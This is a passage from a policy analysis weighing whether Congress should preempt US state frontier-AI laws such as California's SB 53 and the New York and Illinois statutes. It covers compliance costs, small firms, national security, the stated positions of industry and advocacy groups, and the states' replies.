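CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this, more than nine-tenths, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. That revenue depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA chose those assumptions itself. The estimate also covers state AI laws generally, so it is weak evidence about SB 53 and its two counterparts, which regulate a handful of developers and put no duties on the businesses that adopt AI.

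A better estimate would be the extra hours a developer spends complying with a second and third state's laws after complying with the first's. That number is probably small today, but it would grow if several states adopted their own tests and safety standards.

**Small firms.** Start-ups can't hire lawyers in every state the way large companies can. In 2025 an opinion article on Fox News argued that California and Colorado were imposing rules that especially hurt small technology companies and developers of open models. It still opposed blanket preemption and called for Congress to block only the riskiest kinds of bill.

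The complaint is partly justified for a law like Colorado's original AI Act, which also covered businesses that used AI to make decisions, but it is weak against the frontier laws. Most start-ups never train a model with 10^26 operations, and any that do face only the lighter duties until they earn $500 million a year. New York's law also specifies that the company itself must use that much computing power, so it does not cover a start-up that slightly adjusts another company's open model.

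The exemption for small firms may not last. The Legislature said in SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Newsom's office now says that "all AI companies" should follow minimum standards. If all fifty states imposed such standards without exempting small firms, the case for one national rule would be much stronger.

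One argument for a national rule is that one state's AI law can end up governing the rest of the country. A House Judiciary subcommittee held a 2025 hearing on AI whose title presented a choice between a national strategy and "Californication". About a fifth of Americans live in California, New York and Illinois, but a developer will usually follow those states' rules across its whole business. People in the other 47 states had no vote on those rules.

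The objection that California's AI laws affect people who cannot vote there has little force against a disclosure law. A safety framework that OpenAI publishes because of SB 53 is just as useful to a reader in Ohio, who loses nothing by it. The objection is stronger against a nationwide shutdown order, because an Ohio hospital could lose a tool on the decision of an official whom Ohioans cannot vote out. A cap on AI self-improvement could likewise delay products for everyone. The objection therefore applies much more to the November proposals than to the laws already in place. California could partly answer it by limiting shutdown orders to cases in which the model harms Californians.

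In written testimony for the 2025 hearing, Kevin Frazier argued that frontier models are a federal responsibility because AI threatens national security and economic stability. Arnold and Amdur also want Congress, not the states, to control a technology so important to security and foreign relations (*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, 2026).

This is the most convincing of the four arguments. The National Security Agency can run classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and federal officials know what foreign governments are trying to steal. New York put the department that supervises banks and insurers in charge of its law. That department has experience with large companies but no comparable access to intelligence. But federal expertise helps only if the government uses it, and the June order left testing voluntary, so a developer could turn down the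 best-qualified testers in the country.

Federal expertise is also a stronger argument for having federal rules than for removing state ones. A federal agency could run the classified tests while California checked whether companies isolated their test environments. The two would need to coordinate, especially in an emergency.

### Where companies and advocacy groups stand

Industry groups have fought individual state laws and asked Congress for one national rule. CCIA testified against SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. When the White House published its legislative framework in March, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed its urgency but warned that overly restrictive rules might invite legal challenges. CCIA therefore wants a national rule that is also fairly light.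 A federal floor would not create a single rulebook or ensure light regulation.

OpenAI has long wanted uniform national rules. The National Law Review notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a March 2025 submission to the White House that only Congress could preempt state laws. By 2026 it was supporting California's auditing bills while still asking for federal rules to replace state ones. These positions are compatible, since a company may prefer one strict rule to many and still help write the state rules it expects to face in the meantime.

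According to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Anthropic supported SB 53 early but said it would prefer a consistent federal approach. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic opposed overriding state safety laws in 2026 unless the federal law was at least as strong. The White House's March framework would not meet that condition, but a strict federal statute could.

EPIC says that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws. Its director also saw little sign that Washington could agree on legislation to do so (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). EPIC objects to what the administration would put in place of the state laws as well, and Broadband Breakfast reports that it later called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

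### What the states say in reply

The simplest reply to the case for one national rule is that Congress has not acted. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens until it does. Pritzker took a similar view when he signed the Illinois law, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald.

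This is a good argument against a moratorium, which would leave nobody in charge, but a weaker one against a federal law as strict as the state ones. Neither Rubenstein's condition nor Pritzker's complaint rules out such a law. Arnold and Amdur also want Congress to act decisively, so the disagreement is mostly about what states should do until it does.

A second reply is that state laws tend to converge. The three frontier laws support this, as does Utah's bill, whose Republican sponsor used the same thresholds as three Democratic states. But the sample is small and covers only about a year. All three enacted laws deal mainly with disclosure, which companies were already doing voluntarily. States may find it much harder to agree on how safe a model must be.

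States can also try out rules that Congress later adopts. Obernolte and Trahan took much of their June draft from SB 53, including its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In July they shortened the deadline to 72 hours, as in the New York and Illinois laws, and required audits of large developers every year, as Illinois does, instead of every six months. They may have had other reasons for the changes, but they were able to choose from rules already written into state law.

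Congress has little evidence so far of how the state laws it could copy work in practice. Only California's law was in force by late November 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. If Congress passed a ceiling in 2027 that displaced the Illinois law, no one would yet know whether the audits found problems that the companies had missed.
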